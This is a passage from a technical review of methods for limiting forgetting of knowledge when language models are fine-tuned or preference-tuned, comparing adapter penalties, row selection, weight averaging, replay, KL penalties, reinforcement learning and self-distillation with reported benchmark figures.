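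The method needs old data only to score the layers, and Nayak and colleagues use samples from the previous task for this. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) considers a setting in which developers have neither old task data nor the original pretraining text. The method would need a substitute for the samples in that setting.

After training on the eight tasks, the OSFT model scored 47.7 on MMLU, compared with 46.6 for the original chat model, which suggests that much of its knowledge survived. But its school maths score fell from 26.1 to 7.7, so the protection was uneven. The model also kept much of its chat behaviour. Compared with the original chat model on helpfulness, it won 24% of comparisons, tied 56% and lost 20%, whereas the fully tuned model lost 53% and the LoRA model lost 94%. This experiment is close to the reverse of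 the present question, because the original model had already been preference-tuned and the later training risked eroding what it had learned from that.

### Penalising changes to the adapter

LaLoRA, the method that Sliwa and colleagues propose, applies an EWC-style penalty to LoRA's two small matrices, which together are often called an adapter. It adds to the loss

$$\lambda\Big[\sum_i D^A_i\,(A_i - A_{0,i})^2 + \sum_j D^B_j\, B_j^2\Big],$$

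where $D^A_i$ and $D^B_j$ are squared gradients on old data, measured before training, and $A_0$ is the random starting value of $A$. The penalty on $B$ pulls it towards its starting value of zero.

At that starting point, $B$ is zero, so changing $A$ alone leaves $BA$ at zero. Every entry of $A$ therefore has a measured importance of zero, and in practice the penalty applies only to $B$.

Sliwa and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B, using SFT on school maths problems with rank-16 LoRA. They measured old abilities with the same three multiple-choice tests that Biderman and colleagues used. They also tried a plain L2 penalty, which needs no old data. For each penalty, the table shows results at two strengths, one chosen to favour the new task and one to favour old abilities.

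| Training | Old abilities | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| L2 penalty, favouring the new task | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, favouring the new task | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| L2 penalty, favouring old abilities | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, favouring old abilities | 64.9% | 24.0% |

Both penalties preserved more than 2 points on the old abilities without lowering the maths score, so LoRA alone had caused more forgetting than necessary. At that level of learning, LaLoRA's information about old data gave it almost no advantage over the L2 penalty. The information mattered more when Sliwa and colleagues increased retention further. The L2 penalty then lowered the maths score by 6.4 points and LaLoRA by only 0.8, although the L2 maths score varied by several points between runs.

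LaLoRA needs very little old data. The main results used one batch from each of three datasets, and two batches worked only slightly better. However, those datasets were WinoGrande, ARC and HellaSwag, the same benchmarks used to measure forgetting. Using only WinoGrande or only ARC still reduced forgetting on all three, so the benefit isn't limited to the kind of question in the sample. It is less clear whether it would extend to open factual questions. When Kaplan and colleagues gave EWC a sample of known facts, it still preserved far fewer held-out facts than self-distillation did.

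### Training the feed-forward rows that seem least used

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2025) looks for parts of the feed-forward layers that a model can do without. It trains only selected rows of the down-projection matrices and freezes everything else. Each row produces one number in the vector that the layer adds to the model's running state.

To choose the rows, LoKI runs the model on 50 MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects. For each question, it scales a row's contribution up from zero to its actual value in seven steps and averages the gradient of the answer's score across those steps. The rows with the lowest values count as the least important for that question. In each layer, LoKI then trains the same number of rows, choosing those that most often fall in this group. Scoring takes about 16 seconds per question for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a single data-centre GPU, or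 about 13 hours in total, but developers need to do it only once per model.

This selection limits which rows an update can change, but it doesn't limit which inputs the update can affect. A question about Milan can still produce a different value in a trained row. The answer is safe only if later layers make little use of that value when answering.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to call software functions. They compared it with a LoRA model from the developers of the training data, so the two models differ in training settings as well as method.

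| Model | Trained parameters | Function calling | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 65.8 | 73.9 | 63.0 |
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.3 | 64.6 | 46.8 | 42.8 |
| LoKI, 20% of rows | 376 million | 58.2 | 65.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.9 | 65.5 | 71.2 | 61.1 |

LoKI and LoRA performed about equally overall on the new task, but LoKI preserved the old scores much better, while training 9 to 13 times as many parameters. The large differences were on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, the LoRA model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. On TriviaQA, the only test of factual recall, LoRA lost 1.1 points and LoKI lost 0.2 to 0.3, so there was very little factual forgetting to prevent.

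A smaller model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, lost more when Wang and colleagues trained it to grade how relevant a text is to a search query. Its TriviaQA score fell from 24.4 to 20.1 with LoKI at 30% of rows, and to 4.7 with full fine-tuning. The fully tuned model scored zero on three other tests, including HellaSwag. It had probably learned to reply with relevance grades whatever the question, so we can't tell from its TriviaQA score how many facts it had lost.

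A further experiment casts doubt on whether LoKI's scores identify the rows that matter for facts. Wang and colleagues set 1% of the Llama model's rows to zero, choosing either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring rows. Removing the highest-scoring rows cut the school maths score from 84.5 to 15.2, while removing the lowest-scoring ones cut it only to 57.9. But removing the lowest-scoring rows hurt TriviaQA about as much as removing the highest-scoring ones, with the score falling from 65.8 to 62.3 in one case and 62.1 in the other.

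Spreading the changes over all the layers may matter more. In the small Qwen model, TriviaQA fell only to 20.5 when Wang and colleagues trained an equal quota of rows in each layer. Without the quota, it fell to 9.8 when they trained the 10% of rows with the lowest scores anywhere in the network, and to 11.0 when they trained the highest-scoring rows. This resembles half fine-tuning, in which different random choices, each spread across every block, preserved about the same number of facts. Training random rows with an equal quota per layer would show whether choosing rows by their MMLU scores helps preserve factual recall.

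### Removing the adapter

A developer who stores the LoRA adapter separately can switch it off and recover $W_0$ exactly, however much the model forgot during training. This restores every fact that the model could state before LoRA training, though any loss from earlier SFT remains.

Switching off the adapter also removes the learned preference, which exists only in $BA$. For example, if a tuned model answers in the preferred style but places Milan in Greece, switching off the adapter makes it place Milan in Italy again but also returns it to its old style.

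Developers can also undo full fine-tuning by keeping a copy of the earlier model, though that copy is much larger than an adapter. OSFT and LoKI change the original weights, so undoing them also requires a copy of whatever they change.

A service could therefore keep one model in memory, apply the adapter only to some requests, such as chat, and use the original model for factual questions. It would need a reliable way to distinguish these requests, but many involve both chat and facts. For example, someone who asks for help planning a trip to Milan wants a well-written answer that also places the city in the right country.

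## Remedies compared at equal preference reward

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compares many remedies at equal preference reward by plotting scores on old abilities against that reward. An earlier version, published by Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) as *Speciality vs Generality*, covered only supervised fine-tuning. The evidence is old and comes mostly from a 3-billion-parameter model, but it covers penalties, LoRA, averaging and replay in a single set-up.

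### How the comparison worked

Lin and colleagues started from OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model pretrained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. They applied SFT on chat data, then tuned the model on a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simple form of RLHF. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the model trained on the best answer to each prompt. They also used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, and DPO, and extended the work to Mistral 7B.

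To test a remedy, they ran rejection sampling without it until the reward levelled off, saving the best answers along the way. They then trained the starting model on those answers with the remedy in place, so all the remedies that involved training had the same high-reward answers available. But this training step is ordinary SFT on a fixed set of answers, so the results may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT on a model's own answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did at a similar gain on the new task.

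As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation declined, but scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, much as accuracy on known facts did in Kaplan and colleagues' Alpaca experiment. A short training run could therefore seem to cause no forgetting on common-sense questions.

None of these tests measures free recall of facts. Translation and reading comprehension tests supply the text that the model needs. In the first version of the study, the common-sense group consisted of multiple-choice tests, namely two sets of ARC questions, a reading exam, and questions about everyday physical tasks. A model could start making factual errors, such as placing Milan in Greece, without scoring lower on any of them.

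### What each remedy limits

| Remedy | What it does | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends training sooner | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds |
| L1 penalty | Charges for the absolute size of weight changes | Five strengths, 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Charges for the squared size of weight changes | Five strengths, 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Trains low-rank additions to the weights | Ranks 16 to 512 |
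| Distillation | Charges for changes in the model's outputs | Three strengths: 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| Model averaging | Mixes the weights from before and after tuning | Mixing ratios from 0 to 1 |
| Replay | Adds pretraining text to the training data | 0.25 to 4 times as much text as RLHF data |
| KL penalty (PPO only) | Charges for changes in the probabilities of the model's own answers | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |

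The list doesn't include plain freezing. The L1 penalty comes closest, because it tends to leave many weights exactly where they were. Suppose that moving a weight by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the training loss by $0.05\,\delta$. An L1 penalty of strength 0.1 adds $0.1\,\delta$, which is more than the reduction, so the weight stays put. An L2 penalty of the same strength adds $0.1\,\delta^2$, which is less than the reduction for small changes, so the weight moves by 0.25. The L1 penalty therefore works like freezing in which the training data determine which weights are frozen.

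The LoRA runs also partly test freezing. Lin and colleagues needed a rank of 512 to reach a reasonable reward when they froze the attention layers and adapted only the feed-forward layers, but rank 16 was enough when they adapted both. Small updates apparently instill a preference more easily if they can change attention, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that training only the attention layers can teach a model new skills.

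At a given reward, model averaging usually preserved more of the model's old abilities than the other remedies did. This may be partly because averaging is easier to tune. Developers can try any number of averaging ratios without training again, whereas each new setting of the other remedies needs another training run or a saved checkpoint. The three distillation strengths tested were a hundredfold apart, so a much better setting could lie between them.

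The PPO comparison helps show whether limiting the weights adds anything to the KL penalty that RLHF already places on the model's outputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting, so a stronger KL penalty is a natural remedy. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty reduced the losses, but weight averaging preserved much more for the same reward. They couldn't explore penalty strengths below 0.05, because PPO then collapsed before reaching its best reward. Training was unstable even at the settings they used, and they kept the best of three runs.

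### Averaging the weights from before and after

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights after SFT and $\theta$ the weights after preference tuning. The averaged model is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = \alpha\,\theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

The ratio $\alpha$ sets how far each weight moves back towards its old value. If tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, $\alpha = 0.2$ puts it at 0.58. Lin and colleagues report that a ratio of 0.2 reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward. Like the other restrictions, averaging with the SFT model can't restore anything lost in SFT.

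The Milan example shows how averaging could protect a fact. Italy led Greece by 0.5 until an update raised Greece by 0.7 and flipped the answer. If the scores change roughly in proportion to the weights, $\alpha = 0.3$ shrinks the rise to 0.49, and Italy leads again by 0.01. The learned preference also shrinks by 30%, but a model that strongly favours the new style will still use it. Averaging should therefore help most when the old answers flipped by narrow margins and the model favours the new behaviour by a wide margin. Resetting half of the weights, as Hui and colleagues did, would shrink the changes in a similar way.

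This account doesn't explain why averaging did better than early stopping, which also leaves a smaller change. Lin and colleagues offer a theory based on the variety of features that two models use. In their simplified classifier, each model adds up $n$ weak features, each of which can mislead with some probability governed by $p$. The two models have $n_o$ features in common. If their tasks have the same set of possible answers, the accuracies are

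$$\text{each model: } F\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big), \qquad \text{averaged model: } F\!\left((1-p)\,\frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right),$$

where $F$ is an increasing function. Averaging multiplies the quantity inside $F$ by $\sqrt{2n/(n+n_o)}$. With ten features each and four in common, that is about 1.2. With all ten in common it is 1, so averaging gains nothing. The gain comes from combining different clues about the same answer, which stopping early doesn't do.

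The theory predicts that averaging leaves accuracy on both tasks unchanged if they have no answers in common. Country names and polite openings are different outputs, so averaging would preserve factual accuracy under this theory. But the theory assumes that the features are at right angles to one another, and Kaplan and colleagues' experiments suggest that facts interfere because their internal vectors overlap. We can therefore infer little from the theory about that kind of damage.

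The first version of the study roughly indicates how much averaging helps in SFT. Lin and colleagues trained Galactica 1.3B, a science model, on multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA. Its log-likelihood for good answers to general instructions fell from about −255 to −310. Averaging with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised it above −270, recovering nearly three-quarters of the loss, and hardly changed the medical score. After training on PubMedQA, another medical dataset, averaging raised the log-likelihood from about −290 to −270.

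LoRA did even better than averaging after training on PubMedQA, but worse after training on MedMCQA, where it also failed to match full fine-tuning on the medical questions. Lin and colleagues suspect that LoRA had to make larger changes to learn MedMCQA, the harder task. The best remedy may therefore depend on how easily a low-rank update can learn the new material. The experiments measured the probability of instruction answers, so they don't show how many facts either method preserved.

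### Different ratios for different layers

Averaging only some layers changes the trade-off. Lin and colleagues divided the network into three parts from input to output and found that averaging the lower layers was especially useful. They explain this with the same theory, in which lower layers compute features that many tasks share, so two models can provide different features for the same task. This resembles Zheng and colleagues' result that freezing the lowest layers protected old answers during SFT. Unlike freezing, averaging lets those layers help the model learn, then moves them part of the way back.

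One experiment started from a common averaging ratio of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 and lowered it by 0.1 in either the top third or the top two-thirds of the network. Some uneven combinations beat uniform averaging, and some did so consistently across the benchmarks. A developer could then choose the ratios once instead of separately for each ability.

Heterogeneous model averaging makes this choice automatically. It fixes the total amount of averaging and divides it among $K$ groups of layers so as to maximise

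$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_\theta|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_\theta}\log \pi_{\theta(K)}(y \mid x).$$

$\theta(K)$ is the averaged model with a separate ratio for each group. The set $\mathcal{D}_\theta$ contains about 2,000 high-reward answers to the RLHF prompts, generated by the fully tuned model. The method searches for the layers that can move back towards the SFT model with the least effect on those answers. Lin and colleagues report that the method reduced the alignment tax across their benchmarks with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO.

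The method needs no examples of the old abilities, which is useful when nobody can list all the facts worth protecting. Lin and colleagues compared it with AdaMerging, which used labelled reading comprehension questions to set a separate ratio for each of the model's 26 layers. AdaMerging barely preserved the common-sense scores because its data didn't cover them. But the heterogeneous method doesn't measure forgetting either. It protects a fact about Milan only if that fact was disturbed by layers that can be moved back toward their original weights with little loss of reward.

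### Replaying pretraining data

Replay leaves every parameter free and keeps training the model on some of its pretraining data. Lin and colleagues could sample this data at random because OpenLLaMA's is public, and they used up to four times as many replayed tokens as RLHF tokens. Even then, replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation.

They attribute this to how little of the pretraining data the model saw again. The RLHF data came to about 400 million tokens, so four times as much is 1.6 billion, or 0.13% of 1.2 trillion. (The paper gives 0.03%, which corresponds to 400 million tokens.)

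A random sample of this size would include common facts but miss most obscure ones. If 10,000 passages in the pretraining data state that Milan is in Italy, about 13 of them would appear in the sample. A fact stated in only ten passages would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing at all. Replay might still protect it indirectly, by limiting changes to similar facts. Zheng and colleagues got their good results by replaying a much larger share of the old material, at least a fifth of the old questions.

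Replay looks better in the InstructGPT experiments, where Ouyang and colleagues added a pretraining term to the usual RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

This term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and the KL penalty to 0.02. They used eight pretraining examples per reinforcement learning episode, or about 2 million examples over 256,000 episodes. They also mixed 10% pretraining data into the earlier SFT stage.

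The replay term reduced the drops in score on all the public benchmarks tracked, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Scores on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD v2, stayed below GPT-3's. Human raters liked answers from models with and without the term about equally, so replay kept more of the old abilities at a similar level of preference learned.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the KL penalty instead, but that lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD v2. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 itself, rather than from the SFT model, made little difference. This agrees with the PPO results on OpenLLaMA, where a stronger KL penalty was also a poor way to keep old abilities.

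The two studies disagree less about replay than they seem to. Ouyang and colleagues tested different values of $\gamma$ on DROP and SQuAD v2, two reading comprehension benchmarks, and reading comprehension is also where replay beat averaging in OpenLLaMA. Ouyang and colleagues didn't compare replay with averaging the models from before and after RLHF. They also gave the replayed text an extra weight of 27.8, while Lin and colleagues controlled its influence only through the amount of data.

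*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to include old examples in the training data. It studies a toy model that must divide its probability between an old and a new kind of data. SFT on new data alone eventually drives the old share to zero. If a tenth of the training data is old, the best solution gives the old kind exactly a tenth of the probability. A language model has more freedom because it can use the prompt to determine whether the user wants a chat reply or a fact, so it can learn one without losing the other.

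### Averaging in newer models

Newer work supports averaging, though none of it repeats the full comparison. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes pretrained weights with those of the finished chat model. It reports that mixing restored calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. Using the pretrained model in the mix instead of the SFT model could also undo some of the damage from SFT, but it risks losing more of the learned behaviour. Better calibration would help users judge how far to trust an answer about Milan, even if averaging restored no facts.

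Mixing the weights from before and after SFT can have little effect when there is little forgetting to undo. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), SFT lowered a 135-million-parameter model's average on six tests from 41.41% to 41.37%. The best mixture scored 41.50%, and another scored 41.33%, below both the original and the tuned model. The paper calls the difference too small to establish a general benefit. The best mixture was also chosen without considering chat quality, so the models aren't compared at an equal level of preference learned.

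Developers also use averaging for a different task, combining specialist models. *Command A* (2025), on a large commercial Cohere model, describes merging as a coarse operation and reports that a few SFT steps at a low learning rate afterwards markedly improved the merged model. Later preference training also recovered scores that merging had lowered. Further training might also help after averaging an SFT model with a preference-tuned one, although it could disturb old facts again.

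*AutoMixAlign* (2025) compares merging specialist models with two versions of a method that adjusts the mix of training data during preference tuning. In two of three set-ups, both versions had higher average scores than every merged model. In the third, one merged model beat one of the two versions. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) builds model averaging into repeated rounds of DPO.

A developer who has the checkpoints from before and after DPO could measure how averaging them affects factual recall without any further training. They could mix the two at several ratios, then test each mixture on held-out known facts and on chat quality. Freezing layers during tuning would be justified only if it gave a better trade-off between factual recall and chat quality than these mixtures.

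## Changing the data or the objective instead of the parameters

Instead of using freezing, weight penalties or averaging, developers can change which answers a model trains on, or what the loss rewards, and update every parameter. Several recent studies suggest that the choice of training answers strongly affects forgetting. Most compare SFT with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and they rarely test free recall of facts. Applying their results to preference tuning is therefore an inference.

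### Learning from the model's own answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They used either SFT or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on older benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. As the new skill improved, scores on the older benchmarks stayed almost unchanged with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

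To find out why, the three researchers built a much smaller version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. The network answers with a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even image. Suppose that for an image of a 4 it gives a total probability of 0.8 to the even digits, of which 0.4 goes to "4" and 0.05 to "0". The smallest change that makes it always right removes the odd digits and keeps the even ones in their old proportions:

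$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(S)} \;\text{ for } y \in S, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log \pi_0(S).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $S$ is the set of correct answers. The probability of "4" rises to 0.5, and the divergence is 0.22. SFT on data that label every even image "0" would also make the network always right, but the divergence would be 3.0 because all the probability would move to an answer that started at 0.05.

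Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it samples the model's own answers and reweights them. The three researchers prove this for a simplified class of models, but neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions. They also ran SFT on labels drawn from the smallest-change solution, and this caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage came from the answers used for training rather than the algorithm.

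The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit network and 71% in the language models. In the digit network, the sum of absolute weight changes explained only 34%, and a version weighted by Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation, explained 58%. Limiting weight movement therefore limits something only loosely related to forgetting, which fits the weak results of weight penalties in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on real facts.

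The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. The other weights stayed the same because their updates were rounded away. Training used bfloat16, a number format in which the values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. With a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a few weights. The weight changes had full rank under every training method, so low rank can't explain the difference in forgetting either.

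### What this implies for DPO

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's current answers, known as on-policy data, and learns from incorrect answers. Either difference could matter, and *RL's Razor* separates them by comparing four methods, all trained on the chemistry questions.

| Source of the answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
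| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row caused little forgetting, and the two in the bottom row caused more for the same gain. Incorrect answers made little difference.

SimPO is the closest of the four to DPO. Both raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, but SimPO has no reference model. If DPO behaves like SimPO, DPO training on a fixed set of pairs would cause forgetting much as SFT does, whichever parameters are updated.

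The reference model might still make DPO less damaging than SimPO. In Hui and colleagues' Llama 2 models, DPO lowered factual scores less than SFT had, though the two stages used different data. But the reference model limits training only weakly at common settings. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor that scales each pair's gradient falls only from 0.5 to 0.27 when the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown 22,000-fold, so training keeps changing the model well after it has learned which answer to prefer.

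*Retaining by Doing* supports the main finding with more models. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, MMLU and arithmetic puzzles. The SFT answers came from Llama 3.3 70B. After each run, they measured the average drop on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives their results for the larger models in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

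| Model and new task | SFT: gain / drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain / drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

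Some of the SFT losses probably come from changes in how the models answer. After SFT on the puzzles, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, which suggests it had stopped giving ordinary replies. The training may have hidden its abilities instead of erasing them. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that a little retraining can revive forgotten behaviour, including a study of DPO and toxicity by Lee and colleagues (2024).

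Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most runs, which again suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the penalty. The exception was the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Instruction following is the closest of the three tasks to preference tuning, so the KL penalty in RLHF may still reduce forgetting.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

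*Retaining by Doing* and *RL's Razor* differ on how closely forgetting follows KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 across all its models, methods and tasks. A straight line would therefore explain about 27% of the variation (0.52 squared), compared with 71% for the curve fitted in *RL's Razor*.

Pooling the tasks probably lowers the figure. After SFT, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a divergence of 1,255 on the puzzles and 61 on instruction following, but it lost about 25 points on other tasks in both cases. Divergences may not be comparable across tasks because the answers differ in length and form.

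The prediction can also fail within one task. When the same model was trained on MMLU, SFT on the larger model's answers produced a KL divergence of 48 and a loss of 28.9 points. SFT on the small model's own initial answers produced a lower divergence, 39, but a larger loss, 34.6 points. GRPO produced a divergence of 4 and a loss of 0.3 points. In these results, KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from SFT but doesn't reliably rank SFT runs, so it isn't a substitute for testing held-out known facts.

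Sampling answers from the initial model just once isn't enough to prevent forgetting, because the answers become out of date as the model changes during training. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that sampling fresh answers at the start of each epoch worked much better. SFT on those answers matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task and caused little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run also caused less forgetting. The equivalent for DPO would be to sample and judge new pairs between rounds, but these experiments didn't include DPO.

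Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. In a simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, it left the old curve almost intact when the new curve started near its target, but began to damage the old curve when the target was farther away. Training a model to change its tone modestly may therefore be safer than training it to give a very different kind of answer.

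### Self-distillation from a demonstration

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method for cases where a developer has only example answers. It uses the same model in two roles. The student sees a question and writes an answer. The teacher sees the question together with a demonstration of a good answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

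$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $c$ is the demonstration and $\pi_T$ is the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. In practice, reversing the order of the two models in the KL worked better. The teacher both limits change and supplies what the student has to learn, whereas the frozen copy in ordinary self-distillation only limits change.

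Suppose the question asks which regions an earthquake affected. The demonstration names them, so the teacher gives those names a high probability. At other points in the student's answer, such as the opening words, the demonstration makes little difference. The teacher and student assign nearly the same probabilities there, so training changes the student very little. Ordinary SFT would train the student to copy every word of the demonstration.

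In a test on tool use, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model given demonstrations. It solved every example, compared with 42% without the demonstrations. It also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on three skills, updating every parameter. The last column averages six older benchmarks, including the two in the columns before it.

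| Training | New skill | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Six older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.7 | 47.9 | 65.5 |
| Chemistry, SFT | 66.2 | 64.6 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 70.2 | 70.7 | 46.5 | 64.5 |
| Tool use, SFT | 63.2 | 70.2 | 37.5 | 56.0 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 70.6 | 71.5 | 47.3 | 65.4 |
| Medicine, SFT | 35.5 | 70.5 | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| Medicine, self-distillation | 40.2 | 71.5 | 47.3 | 65.4 |

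Models trained with self-distillation learned more of each skill than those trained with SFT and kept nearly all of their old scores, even though no parameters were restricted. This is strong evidence that freezing isn't the only way to prevent forgetting, but weaker evidence that self-distillation protects factual knowledge. SFT lowered MMLU by less than 2 points in two of the three skills, so there was little loss on that test to prevent. SFT's largest loss was in instruction following, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 after training on chemistry.

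Shenfeld and colleagues also used the method to teach the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended. On questions about these disasters, the model got every detail right 89% of the time after self-distillation, compared with 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. The scores for older abilities come only from the skill runs, so they don't show whether the model would have kept its old facts while learning new ones this way.

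Preference tuning may be a harder case for self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the method struggled when the model had to greatly change how it writes, for example to start writing out its reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter model also did worse with self-distillation than with SFT because it made poor use of the demonstrations. Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. A developer could use the preferred answer in each pair as the demonstration, but this would ignore the rejected answer, and the experiments didn't test it.

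### When self-distillation forgets more

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a close relative of the method, performed badly over a longer sequence of tasks. In SDPO, the teacher sees feedback on the student's answer or other helpful information. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SDPO with GRPO while training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Both methods use the model's own answers.

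SDPO learned mathematics faster than GRPO. With a frozen teacher, it raised the score on a competition test from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But after all four stages, the SDPO model's score on that test had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. A version whose teacher followed the student more quickly collapsed to near zero after the third stage. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category.

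Training on the model's own answers is therefore not enough. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, whereas SDPO gives the model a target for every token, so it can teach accidental habits in the teacher's wording. If the teacher then copies the student, it reinforces those habits. *iSDFT* (2026) similarly argues that the original method puts learning ahead of stability because it treats the teacher's full distribution as the target.

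In separate runs on single subjects, Wang and colleagues found that performance mostly improved on tasks very similar to or very different from the training data, and fell most on those in between. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell after SDPO on every subject. The overall pattern resembles the experiments with invented places, where new names damaged old facts more when the model represented the two similarly. Preference data that discuss geography in passing might therefore harm the Milan fact more than data about code, though no experiment has tested this.

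Even so, MMLU scores rose or fell by only about 2 points in the single-subject SDPO runs. A model can lose reasoning or tool-use ability without losing as much factual knowledge.

### Training in stages or all at once

Another option is to optimise the SFT and preference losses together instead of one after the other. When the two stages run in sequence, the second stage's loss does not directly reward preserving what the model learned in the first. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches.

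A one-parameter example shows why training on two losses in sequence can be worse than training on them together. Suppose the first loss is $\theta^2$ and the second is $(\theta-1)^2$. Training on the first and then the second ends at $\theta=1$, where the losses sum to 1, while training on both together ends at $\theta=0.5$, where they sum to 0.5. Running each stage for longer doesn't help, because the second stage still ends at the minimum of the second loss.

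Fernando and colleagues prove a similar result for actual DPO and SFT losses in a simplified language model. They measure how far the final model $\hat\theta$ is from the best compromise:

$$G_\lambda = \lambda f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\hat\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta\big[\lambda f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)\big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two losses. For some datasets, this gap stays above a fixed positive value however long each stage runs. The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. It shows only that such datasets exist, so it doesn't establish that every two-stage pipeline has a serious problem.

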